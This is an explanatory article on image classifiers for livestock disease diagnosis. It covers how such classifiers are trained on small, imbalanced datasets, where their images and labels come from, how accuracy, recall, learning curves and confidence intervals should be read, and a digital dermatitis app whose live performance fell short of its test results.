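# Reliability of image classifiers for livestock disease diagnosis trained on small, imbalanced datasets

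## What do these classifiers do, and what are they trained on?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For livestock disease, the picture shows an animal, part of an animal, or something it has left behind, such as droppings, and the classes are a few diseases and "healthy". For example, a farmer photographs a cow with a phone and the program returns "lumpy skin disease". Researchers have built these classifiers for cattle, poultry, pigs and sheep, often training them on a few hundred or a few thousand photographs. The rarest disease in a collection tends to have the fewest photographs.

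There is much less research on disease classifiers for livestock than for pets. *Review of applications of deep learning in veterinary diagnostics and animal health* (2025) covers 39 studies that applied deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to animal disease. Of these, 84 percent concern dogs or cats, and only 5 percent use photographs or video. The review's search was limited to PubMed, a medical database, so it probably missed livestock classifiers published in computing journals.

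Demand for these classifiers comes largely from a shortage of people who can examine the animals. *Poultry diseases diagnostics models using deep learning* (Machuve, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Tanzania one extension officer (a field adviser to farmers) serves 10,000 to 20,000 farmers, and a laboratory takes three to four days to return a result on a sample of droppings. *Poultry fecal imagery dataset for health status prediction* (Aworinde, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Nigerian farmers often lose flocks because diagnosis comes late or they lack a trustworthy expert. Abattoirs have a different reason for wanting classifiers. Farms can learn what diseases their pigs had from lesions still visible at slaughter, but scoring the lesions by hand is too slow and costly for systematic use, according to *Scoring pleurisy in slaughtered pigs using convolutional neural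 networks* (Trachtman, Bergamini and colleagues, 2020).

Lumpy skin disease and foot-and-mouth disease, both viral infections of cattle, recur throughout this literature. Lumpy skin disease raises nodules on the hide, while foot-and-mouth disease causes blisters in the mouth and on the feet and teats. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) reports that India's 2022 lumpy skin epidemic affected about 2.4 million cattle and killed over 110,000, and that foot-and-mouth disease costs endemic regions 6.5 to 21 billion US dollars a year. The paper also stresses that nobody can confirm either disease by sight without a laboratory test such as PCR, which detects the pathogen's genetic material. Burst foot-and-mouth blisters, for instance, look like the sores of other infections.

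Other projects address digital dermatitis (ulcers on cows' feet), mastitis (inflammation of the udder) and the poultry diseases coccidiosis, salmonella and Newcastle disease. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* lists systems used on pig slaughter lines for pleurisy, pneumonia, milk-spot liver, pericarditis and tail lesions. Some projects target conditions that an onlooker could not see directly. *'The Taurus'* (2023), a phone app, includes classes for Johne's disease (a bowel infection) and milk fever (a shortage of calcium in the blood), though a photograph can show at most the wasting or posture that goes with them. FarmingUK's *Cattle could be screened for bovine TB using new AI eye technology* (October 2026) described a Scottish project to screen cattle for tuberculosis with an eye scan.

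### From photograph to label

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, neural networks that build up image features by sliding small filters across the picture. *Lumpy skin disease diagnosis in cattle* (Saqib, Iqbal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a classifier based on MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, processes a photograph.

The first step is to shrink the photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. Shrinking removes much detail. *Early Detection of Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle Using Deep Learning* (Senthilkumar, Sindhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that lumpy skin nodules measure up to 5 cm across. If the frame is three metres wide, each pixel covers about 1.3 cm, so even the largest nodule spans fewer than four pixels.

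A filter is a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps and respond to combinations, such as a rounded bump with a shadow on one side. Between these layers, pooling shrinks each map, for example by keeping the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. In the network of Saqib and colleagues, the first layer produces 32 maps, which pooling reduces to 112 × 112; the next produces 96 maps, reduced to 56 × 56; and the last leaves 576 maps of 7 × 7. The network flattens these into one list of numbers, passes it through a layer of 40 units, and outputs one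 score per class.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive shares that add up to one. For three classes with scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the share of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose a photograph scores 2.0 for healthy, 3.5 for lumpy skin disease and 0.5 for foot-and-mouth disease. The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 33.1 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.18, 0.79 and 0.04 after rounding. The program outputs the label with the largest share, "lumpy skin disease", and may also show "79%".

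Because the shares must add up to one, the program cannot answer "none of these" unless its builders included such a class. A classifier with only the three classes above will label a cow with ringworm as one of the three. The percentage can also be misleading. In tests by Saqib and colleagues, two lumpy cows photographed from a distance were classified as healthy with over 90 percent confidence, and a poor picture of a healthy cow's leg was classified as lumpy with 62 percent confidence, apparently because of its black colouring.

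A detector draws a box around each lesion and names it. Some programs combine detection with classification. *Adaptive Hybrid Optimizer based Framework for Lumpy Skin Disease Identification* (Ubaidullah, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes LUMPNet, which first locates nodules and then classifies the animal as affected or healthy. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut the picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another instead of sliding filters over the picture. They also produce one score per class, so what follows applies to them too.

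### Training and transfer learning

Training sets the filter weights. It starts from weights that give poor answers and changes them a little at a time to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss. For one photograph the loss is −ln(p), where p is the share the network gave to the correct class. If the cow in the example does have lumpy skin disease, the loss is −ln(0.79), about 0.24. If she has foot-and-mouth disease, it is −ln(0.04), about 3.2. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The training program averages the loss over a batch of photographs, works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that average, and adjusts the weights slightly. Senthilkumar and colleagues used batches of 32 and went through their pictures ten times.

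A network with millions of weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still be useless on others. Researchers therefore divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which of several networks to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the accuracy they report. Machuve and colleagues, for example, kept 20 percent of their images for testing and used 15 percent of the remainder for validation.

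Senthilkumar and colleagues split their pictures 90 to 10 into training and validation sets, with no separate test set. They compared ten networks on the validation pictures and reported the scores from those same pictures. The best of ten scores on one small set is usually a little higher than that network would get on new pictures, and without a test set we can't tell how much higher.

Few livestock projects have enough photographs to train a network from scratch, so most use transfer learning. They take a network already trained on a large general collection, usually ImageNet, which has over 14 million labelled pictures, and fit all or part of it to the disease images. The network's early filters detect edges, textures and colours, which look much the same across different subjects, so they also work on pictures of livestock.

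One way to do this is to freeze the borrowed network, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a new final layer. Valerio and Ticona did this with six networks. One of them, ConvNeXt-Base, has 87.6 million weights and reduces each photograph to 1,024 numbers, so a final layer that maps those numbers to three classes needs only 3,075 weights. They trained all 150 final layers in the study, 25 per network, in 6.2 minutes on a single graphics processor.

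The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues to train some or all of the pretrained weights, in very small steps to preserve what the network has already learned. The gain varies considerably. On photographs of chicken droppings, Machuve and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the test accuracy of MobileNetV2 from 87.5 to 97.1 percent, but that of InceptionV3, another pretrained network, only from 94.8 to 94.9 percent. Fine-tuning also requires estimating many more weights from a small dataset.

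### Where the photographs and labels come from

Many of the pictures come from ordinary phones. Aworinde and colleagues photographed droppings on Nigerian farms at different times of day to vary the light. Dairy researchers often use video from the milking parlour, where every cow passes the same spot. *AI-Based Teat Shape and Skin Condition Prediction for Dairy Management* (2024) describes a program that reads the stall number in each frame, checks that all the teats are visible and centred, and saves the frames that pass in a separate folder for each cow and milking, so that pictures of the same animal can be identified.

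Dwivedi, Henige and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time digital dermatitis detection in dairy cows on Android and iOS apps*, took one still per second from video of a single farm in the American Midwest, and one veterinarian graded the feet. This produced 240 examples of healthy feet and 17 of the rarest grade, an open red ulcer. Although the tool is meant to catch the disease early, they left out the earliest stage because lesions under 2 cm do not show up reliably on a cow standing in the parlour.

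An expert at the abattoir can look at the organ itself. For *Cross-species AI*, two veterinarians photographed 229 lamb lungs in Italian abattoirs, and five veterinarians independently scored each picture as healthy or diseased. Using several scorers at least reveals disagreement. Laboratory labels are rarer still, mostly because of their price. Machuve and colleagues could afford PCR for only part of their Tanzanian collection, and animal health professionals labelled the rest by eye.

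Many studies download a public dataset in which each image's label is the name of its folder or file. *SAAM-VetNet*, for instance, uses a collection of more than 4,100 pictures from the dataset-sharing website Kaggle, with folders for anthrax, blackquarter, foot-and-mouth disease, haemorrhagic septicaemia and healthy animals. Valerio and Ticona examined the file names in another Kaggle collection, of 3,244 photographs, and found exports from cameras and messaging apps alongside 390 pictures from breed-catalogue series. They found no record of who had assigned the labels or what criteria they used.

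The *Lumpy Skin Images Dataset* is a typical case. Contributors at the University of Jammu published it in August 2022 on Mendeley Data, a public repository. It has 324 pictures in a lumpy skin folder and 700 in a normal skin folder, all resized to 256 × 256 pixels. Their description does not cover where the photographs came from, how many animals they show, or who decided which animals had the disease. Senthilkumar and colleagues, who trained on the dataset, noted that it includes several breeds of cattle and some yaks.

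The same images may well appear in datasets with other names. Valerio and Ticona used a dataset from Zenodo, another repository, with 322 lumpy and 697 normal images, also at 256 × 256 pixels. These figures are too close to those of the Mendeley set to look like chance. Senthilkumar and colleagues added a second dataset of 703 lumpy and 1,520 healthy images, some of them copies altered by flipping, rotating and cropping. Lumpy images make up 31.6 percent of it, the same share as in the Mendeley set. It may be an enlarged version of the same collection, though the proportions alone cannot prove it.

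Labels taken from search terms can be less reliable than folder names. In *Health Detection on Cattle Compressed Images in Precision Livestock Farming*, Tapias, Cardona and colleagues (2021) gathered about 1,000 pictures from Google Images and Bing Images. They labelled the results for "cow" as healthy and the results for "cow + sick" as sick. They converted the pictures to greyscale, used 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, and trained a convolutional network with Teachable Machine, a Google tool that requires no programming.

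Search engines rank pictures largely by the words around them, so a search for "cow" can also return sick cows, and a search for "cow + sick" can return cows with any illness or a veterinarian working beside a healthy animal. A network trained on these labels would learn to tell apart the kinds of web page the pictures came from at least as easily as it would learn to tell sick cows from healthy ones. This was a semester project at a Colombian university, though, and its main subject was image compression. The team reported compression ratios, running times and memory use but no classification accuracy, although they had aimed to keep the loss of accuracy below 5 percent.

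### Measures of accuracy

Plain accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. It can be misleading when classes differ in size, as an invented example with 200 test photographs shows. The table, called a confusion matrix, sets the true condition (rows) against the classifier's answer (columns).

| True condition | Called healthy | Called lumpy skin | Called foot-and-mouth | Total |
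|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 136 | 3 | 1 | 140 |
| Lumpy skin disease | 4 | 46 | 0 | 50 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The correct answers are on the diagonal and total 184 of 200 (136 + 46 + 2), an accuracy of 92 percent. But the classifier identified only two of the ten animals with foot-and-mouth disease and classified five of the other eight as healthy.

Recall, which veterinary diagnosticians call sensitivity, is the share of true cases of a class that the classifier finds. For foot-and-mouth disease it is 2/10, or 0.20. Specificity is the share of animals without the disease that the classifier correctly clears, which is 189 of 190, or 0.99. Precision, or positive predictive value in diagnostics, is the share of the classifier's positive calls that are correct. Two of its three foot-and-mouth calls were correct, so precision is 0.67.

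F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low. The F1 for foot-and-mouth disease is 0.31.

| Class | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Lumpy skin disease | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

In the healthy row, specificity is the share of sick animals that the classifier kept out of the healthy class, 51 of 60.

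Two averages summarize the table and weight every class equally, regardless of size. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls, (0.97 + 0.92 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.70. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 values, 0.72. Both are far below the plain accuracy of 92 percent because the smallest class, with ten photographs, counts as much as the healthy class, with 140. A program that labeled every picture "healthy" would have an accuracy of 70 percent on this test and a balanced accuracy of 0.33.

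The choice of measure can change which network looks best. The percentages that Senthilkumar and colleagues reported for the Mendeley pictures are consistent with a validation set of 102 photographs, 32 of them showing lumpy skin disease. MobileNetV2 reached 93 percent accuracy and classified every healthy animal correctly, but it would have missed seven of the 32 diseased ones. Xception, another pretrained network, reached 90 percent accuracy but would have missed only one.

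## How many images are enough for training and for testing?

A small dataset limits both how much a classifier can learn and how precisely researchers can measure its performance. For example, the comparison of Xception with MobileNetV2 relied on about 32 diseased cattle, and a different 32 could have produced noticeably different counts of missed cases.

No general figure exists for how many training images are enough, because the number depends on the disease, the photographs and the network. A research team can estimate the number for its own project with a learning curve. It can calculate the number of test images with standard formulas, and the result is often larger than people expect.

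### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a classifier's error on new images falls as its training set grows. The fall usually follows a power law:

error ≈ a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training images, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how steeply it falls. The constant c is the error that remains no matter how many more images of the same kind the team collects. It comes from wrong labels, diseases that look alike, and lesions too small to see once the photograph is shrunk.

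If a = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.05, the formula gives an error of 30 percent with 100 images, 18 percent with 1,000 and 11 percent with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in images halves the part of the error above c, so going from 100 to 1,000 images reduces the error about twice as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

The number of images needed to reduce error depends heavily on the exponent b. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) cites earlier work on several computer vision tasks in which b typically lay between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.35, halving the error above c takes about seven times as many images. At 0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as many, so a team with a curve that flat would do better to spend its money on something other than more images.

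To fit a curve, the team first sets aside one test set. It draws random subsets of the remaining images, say 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, trains a fresh copy of the network on each, and records the test error. It repeats this several times per size, because different random sets of 50 images can give quite different results. It then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the average errors. If c is known, this means fitting a straight line, since log(error − c) = log a − b·log n.

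The chest X-ray study is a good test of whether such a curve can predict performance with more training patients. The team trained on 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 patients and measured the AUC ten times at each size. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The curve fitted to these results, plus an artificial starting point at one patient and an AUC of 0.5, almost exactly predicted the AUC at 6,000 patients. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 800 patients.

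Livestock teams usually have to fit their curves to much less data, and results from small training sets are noisy. *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning* (2015) describes a curve for recognising body parts in medical images, with training set sizes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Accuracy varied so much at the smaller sizes that the researchers gave more weight to the results at 100 and 200.

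The training settings may also need to change with the size of the set. In *Improving Animal Monitoring Using Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) and Deep Learning*, a convolutional network for recognising cattle, horses, deer and geese from a drone did best with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.01 when trained on 10 percent of the sample, and 0.001 when trained on 20 percent. A team that tunes its settings only at the largest size will therefore understate how well the network can do at small sizes, and the learning curve will look too steep.

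How a team draws its subsets also affects what the curve measures. *Development and Analysis of a CNN- and Transfer-Learning-Based Classification Model* describes a test on motion-sensor data from dairy cows. The smallest training set had one sample of each of three behaviours from each of 56 files, and each file held one cow's data for one day. The next set had two samples of each behaviour from the same files. The resulting curve measures the value of more recordings from the same cows, but a team planning to collect more data usually wants to know what new cows would add. To measure that, the subsets should contain whole animals, for example 20 cows in one and 40 in the next.

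### Why each class has its own curve

Published learning curves for photographs of livestock disease are hard to find. The closest large experiment on animal images is *How many images do I need?* (2020), which used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with equal numbers for each species. As the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 images per class, recall rose by 12 to 66 percent and precision by 15 to 63 percent. Accuracy rose by only 4 to 14 percent, so it did not reflect most of the benefit. Improvement slowed after about 150 images per class and was slight after 500. The researchers recommended 150 to 500 images per class for projects with limited resources.

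That range is a reasonable first guess for livestock but probably optimistic, because telling two stages of a foot ulcer apart depends on a small patch of skin rather than on the shape of the whole animal, as it does with a deer and a fox.

The wide spread in recall suggests that some classes need many more pictures than others. A cattle study provides figures on this, though for feed rather than disease. Pi, Kaniyamattam and colleagues (2026), in *ASAS-NANP SYMPOSIUM*, trained a network to grade how much feed remained in the bunks of a Texas research feedlot. They labelled 183 images for training and development, then tested the network on 7,905 other frames taken there on different days. Overall accuracy was 91 percent.

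| Feed left in the bunk | Original training images | Recall on 7,905 frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 100% |
| Scattered | 45 | 96% |
| Thin layer | 24 | 75% |
| 25 to 50 percent | 8 | 89% |
| More than 50 percent | 33 | 98% |
| Untouched | 5 | 73% |

Thirteen images were enough for the network to recognize an empty feed bunk, which looks unlike any of the other classes. Twenty-four were not enough for a thin layer of feed, which it sometimes mistook for scattered feed. It also confused untouched feed with bunks more than half full, a distinction that people find hard too. Similarly, a classifier probably needs fewer images to recognize a cow covered in nodules than an early foot ulcer.

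So the size of the whole dataset says little about any one disease. If a collection has 960 healthy animals and 40 with foot-and-mouth disease, the foot-and-mouth class is at n = 40 on its own curve, and another 1,000 healthy animals will barely move it. (Unequal class sizes also cause trouble of their own, even when every class has plenty of pictures.)

Poor labels make all of these learning curves worse. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's performance on photographs of prairie crops and weeds followed a power law in the number of training images. Introducing wrong labels disproportionately increased the number of images the network needed to reach the same performance. Many livestock collections have labels of unknown origin, so their image counts probably overstate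 their value for training.

### What transfer learning and augmentation add

A few hundred pictures can be enough mainly because of transfer learning. Pi and colleagues started from ResNet18, a small network already trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, and adjusted all its weights in about ten minutes. They expected that they would have needed substantially more labelled images to get a similar result without pretraining.

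The choice of pretrained network can matter as much as adding many images to the dataset. Valerio and Ticona compared six networks, including three vision transformers that shared an architecture but were pretrained on different data and with different methods. They froze all three and trained new final layers on the same 1,277 cattle photographs. On pictures from other sources, the three networks' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.819 to 0.906.

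However, freezing leaves a network with fewer trainable weights. Beck and colleagues found that reducing the number of trainable weights, like having wrong labels, meant the network needed disproportionately more images to perform as well. A frozen network may therefore do better than an unfrozen one with 200 images but worse with 5,000. Learning curves for both would show the number of images at which the better choice changes.

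Even with transfer learning, a network learns which textures indicate digital dermatitis only from labelled pictures of feet. If no training picture shows the earliest stage of a disease, the network has no class for that stage, however good its starting weights are.

Augmentation makes altered copies of the training images, for example by rotating, shifting or brightening them. Pi and colleagues turned five pictures of untouched feed into 45 by rotating them by up to 15 degrees, shifting them by up to 10 percent, and changing their scale and perspective. Such copies teach a network that a small change of angle or position doesn't alter the class, which is useful when the camera or the animal moves. But the 45 pictures still showed the same five heaps of feed, just as a rotated photograph of a cow with lumpy skin disease shows no new nodules or breed.

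Some alterations may even remove visible signs of disease. Dwivedi and colleagues blurred some of their pictures of cows' feet and turned some grey. The active stage of digital dermatitis is by definition a red lesion, so the grey copies may have made the network rely less on the colour that marks it. For later versions, they planned to vary brightness and contrast, which is closer to what changes in a milking parlour.

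### Can a general-purpose model do without training images?

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, seem to avoid the need to collect scarce training images. A farmer could send a chatbot a photograph and ask what is wrong with the animal. However, few tests have used photographs of sick livestock, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

In the closest test on a livestock disease, *Toward AI-Assisted Poultry Coccidiosis Diagnosis* (Alsalama, Kubba and Abu Talib, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 on 4,225 microscope images of *Eimeria*, the parasites that cause coccidiosis in chickens. The model's answers to an open question included "fungi" and "helminth" (a worm), both wrong. When given a list of the seven possible species, it was right 14.9 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common species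 in the set would be right 20 percent of the time.

Gemini 1.5 labeled about three quarters of all the pictures as *E. tenella*, whatever they showed. Its recall was therefore about 75 percent for that species and zero for three others. In earlier work, networks trained specifically on these parasites reached 90 to 97 percent. Gemini 1.5 was several generations old by the time the paper appeared, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

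Foris, Sheng and colleagues, in *AI for One Welfare* (2025), tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on cleanliness rather than disease in live cattle, asking it whether a cow's hind leg, hindquarter and udder were clean or dirty. They gave it written instructions and four example pictures for each body part. Even when the test pictures showed only the relevant body part, accuracy was 71 percent for the hind leg, 62 percent for the hindquarter and 52 percent for the udder, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model called every dirty leg dirty, but it also called most of the clean ones dirty. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only eight test pictures per body part, though the model judged each one ten times.

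Results for pictures of pets seem similar. *VetClaw* (Hasan, AlSobeh and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B, on 443 photographs of dogs' skin in four classes. The models were right 33 and 32 percent of the time, respectively, from the picture alone. They reached 48 and 52 percent on a second set with 22 classes of pet disease.

Adding a written description of the symptoms raised all four figures to between 72 and 94 percent. But on the dog pictures, InternVL3 scored 100 percent from the description alone, and adding the photograph lowered its score to 94 percent. The descriptions evidently nearly revealed the answer, a risk that Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. On *PetQA* (2026), a set of questions about real dogs and cats answered by veterinarians, all the models tested did worse when a question included an image.

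The most useful comparison between collecting pictures to train a classifier and using a general model comes from agriculture more broadly. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models with questions worded for crops and weeds. The best model reached 54.9 percent on multiple-choice questions, and none exceeded 35.6 percent on open-ended questions. YOLO11, a small conventional network, reached 77.3 percent after training on ten labelled pictures per class. When the right answer was missing from a list of plausible options, most of the general models chose a wrong disease or species more often than "None of the above".

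None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do much better. For the models they did test, a few dozen labelled pictures helped more than general knowledge did. Even if a model needs no training pictures, test pictures are necessary to measure how often it is right about foot-and-mouth disease.

### Counting animals instead of photographs

Ten photographs of one cow contain less information than one photograph each of ten cows, because photographs of the same cow show the same coat and lesions, often in the same light. If the classifier gets one of these photographs wrong, it will probably get several wrong.

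Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For a test set, it measures how similar the results are for different photographs of the same animal. If ρ is 0, knowing that the classifier was right about one picture of a cow tells you nothing about the next. If ρ is 1, it is right about all the pictures of a cow or wrong about all of them. With m photographs per animal, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than it would be for independent photographs by a factor called the design effect:

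design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula has this form because each photograph is correlated with the m − 1 others of the same animal. Dividing the number of photographs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent animals, photographed once each, that would give an equally precise estimate.

If a dataset has 1,000 photographs of 100 animals, ten of each, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. Taking 100 photographs of each animal instead of ten would raise the total to 10,000 but the effective sample size only to about 198. At this ρ, more photographs of the same 100 animals can never raise it past 200. Adding ten photographs each of another 100 animals to the original dataset would double the effective sample size from 182 to about 364.

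The formula is exact for averages such as accuracy or recall, which are what testing measures, but it is only a rough guide for training. Extra views of the same cow can still help a network learn to ignore camera angle, much as augmentation does.

*Separable Confident Transductive Learning for Dairy Cows Teat-End Condition Classification* uses 1,529 pictures of teats from 398 cows on two New York farms. The test set has 380 pictures from around 70 cows, or about 5.4 per cow. If ρ were 0.5, those 380 pictures would be equivalent to about 118 independent ones, and if it were 0.2, about 200. Cows on the same farm also resemble one another in breed, bedding and milking equipment, so a second design effect applies to farms, and the dataset includes very few of them.

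Researchers can estimate ρ from their own results only if they recorded which animal is in each picture, and most public collections have no such record. Valerio and Ticona reported a design effect of 1.02 for their cattle photographs, close to the value of 1 expected for independent pictures. However, they calculated it for groups of near-identical images after removing nearly all the repeats, so two quite different photographs of the same cow would have counted as independent. They say that neither of their collections identifies the animals.

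Identifying individual animals is harder still in poultry houses, where thousands of birds look alike. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Integrating Physiological Biomarkers into Precision Livestock Farming for Laying Hens*, searched 1,735 records and found only seven studies that compared a sensor's output with an independent measure of health in the same bird. They recommend identifying individual birds in future work. A test set should share no animals with the training set, which is impossible to check unless the animals are identified.

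### How large does a test set need to be?

If a classifier finds every case of a disease in the test set, its measured recall is 100 percent, whether there was one case or a thousand. A confidence interval shows how uncertain that figure is, and it is much wider for one case than for a thousand. The exact binomial interval, the usual choice for small numbers, contains every value of the true recall that is reasonably compatible with the result.

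If a classifier gets all n cases right, the lower limit of the 95 percent interval for its recall is 0.025^(1/n). This is because a classifier with true recall p has a pⁿ chance of getting all n right, and the lower limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5 percent. For three cases, the limit is the cube root of 0.025, or 0.29.

| Cases found | Measured recall | 95% interval for the true recall |
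|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| 103 of 103 | 100% | 96.5% to 100% |

A classifier that misses nearly every case can still get a perfect score when it is tested on only one. To show with this method that recall is above 90 percent, a classifier must find at least 36 cases without a miss.

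The last row is an actual result from Valerio and Ticona's study, in which five of the six networks found all 103 foot-and-mouth images in a set from outside the training collection. The sixth found 102. The interval for that result is about 94.7 to almost 100 percent, so the sixth network may be just as good as the others.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the 103 images came from only 40 animals, and the classifier got either all or none of each animal's images right, the lower limit would be 91 percent instead of 96.5 percent. The intervals also account only for random sampling error, not for future photographs that differ in kind from the test images.

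In a small project, every picture of a rare disease in the test set is one fewer for training. Cross-validation eases this problem. Valerio and Ticona divided their 1,277 development photographs into five parts, each with 28 or 29 foot-and-mouth images. They trained on four parts, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Each of the 144 foot-and-mouth images was tested once, by a classifier that had not trained on it. A single 90 to 10 split would have left only about 14 for testing. But cross-validation doesn't make the pictures more varied, so they still needed the outside set.

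For a planned study, the calculation runs the other way, from the precision wanted to the number of animals. If the expected sensitivity is p and the acceptable margin is d on either side, the number of diseased animals needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, requires 139 diseased animals in the test set (3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, rounded up). Narrowing the margin to 2 points raises the number to 865.

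Finding that many diseased animals is the hard part. If the disease affects 2 percent of animals, a team that photographs animals as they come through the milking parlour must screen some 6,900 to expect enough cases. These would include almost 6,800 healthy animals, enough to measure a specificity of 95 percent to within about half a percentage point. Accuracy figures are therefore much less precise for rare classes than for common ones, even though the rare classes are usually the reason for building the classifier.

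If the cases are clustered in herds, with ten per herd and a within-herd correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the team needs about 263 cases instead of 139. The team could save effort by photographing animals already known to be ill, but these are likely to be the obvious cases, and the measured sensitivity would then be too high.

### The digital dermatitis app

The phone app from Dwivedi and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows what can happen when both the training set and the test set are small. The team published both a laboratory score and a live trial of the same system, which few livestock projects have done.

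The app is a detector with five grades. M0 is healthy skin. M2 is the active stage, a red ulcer more than 2 cm across, and M2P is the same ulcer surrounded by overgrown tissue. M4H and M4P are chronic stages, M4H with thickened skin and M4P with wart-like growths. The team fine-tuned a pretrained YOLOv5 network on 363 images and tested it on 46 others, all from the same farm.

The mean average precision on those 46 images was 0.95. For each class, the evaluation program ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and tracks precision and recall while moving down the list. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for that class, and the mean average precision is the mean over all classes. In this test, a box counted as correct if it had the right grade and the area it shared with the veterinarian's box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

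That mean weights every class equally. The test images contained one M2 lesion and three M2P lesions, so these four lesions determined two fifths of the score. Both classes scored above 0.99. Without these two classes, the mean would have been about 0.93, which is still high, but the 0.95 is almost no evidence of how well the model performs on active ulcers.

The team then tested the app live on cows' feet, using an iPhone and an Android phone, and compared its grades with an investigator's. The table compares the two tests. The paper's text gives only the main errors for healthy feet, so the live figures in that row are upper limits.

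| Grade | Labelled examples | In the test set | Recall on the test set | Correct live, iOS | Correct live, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0, healthy | 240 | 29 | 0.71 | at most 32 of 43 | at most 23 of 43 |
| M2, active ulcer | 17 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| M2P, ulcer with overgrowth | 51 | 3 | 0.99 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| M4H, thickened skin | 114 | 14 | 0.85 | 19 of 23 | 17 of 23 |
| M4P, wart-like growth | 108 | 11 | 1.00 | 23 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

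The team summarised the live results with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a veterinarian and an app each label 60 of 100 feet healthy and 40 diseased, and they agree on 80 feet. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the feet. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

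In live use, kappa was 0.57 on iOS (95% interval 0.49 to 0.65) and 0.38 on Android (0.29 to 0.47), which count as "moderate" and "fair" agreement on the scale the team used. These figures cover the 109 feet left after excluding those that could not be graded. The investigator could not grade 39 of the original 161 because of dirt or bad light.

Kappa and mean average precision are different measures, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.57 doesn't tell us how much performance fell. The recalls are easier to compare. For M2P, the app got all three test cases right, which gives an interval of 29 to 100 percent. Three cases were too few to show that the app could find these lesions, and in live use on iOS it found 2 of 7, or 29 percent, at the bottom of that range. The live samples were also small. The intervals are 4 to 71 percent for iOS and 18 to 90 percent for Android, which found 4 of 7,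 so these results don't show that Android was better at finding M2P.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results on wart-like growths. The app found all 11 in the test set but only 23 of 36 in live use on iOS. If its true recall on the test images had been 23/36, it would have found all 11 less than 1 percent of the time, so the growths were probably harder to detect on the live feet.

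Dwivedi and colleagues write that their test results "look too good to be true" and attribute them to training and test images taken under the same conditions, which made the patterns easy to recognise. In live use, the light, angle and distance from the foot varied. They attribute the failures on M2 and M2P to the small number of training and test examples, and the confusion of healthy feet with M4H to their similar appearance. The images were also stills taken from video at one-second intervals, so the 46 test images may have included feet that also appeared in the training images.

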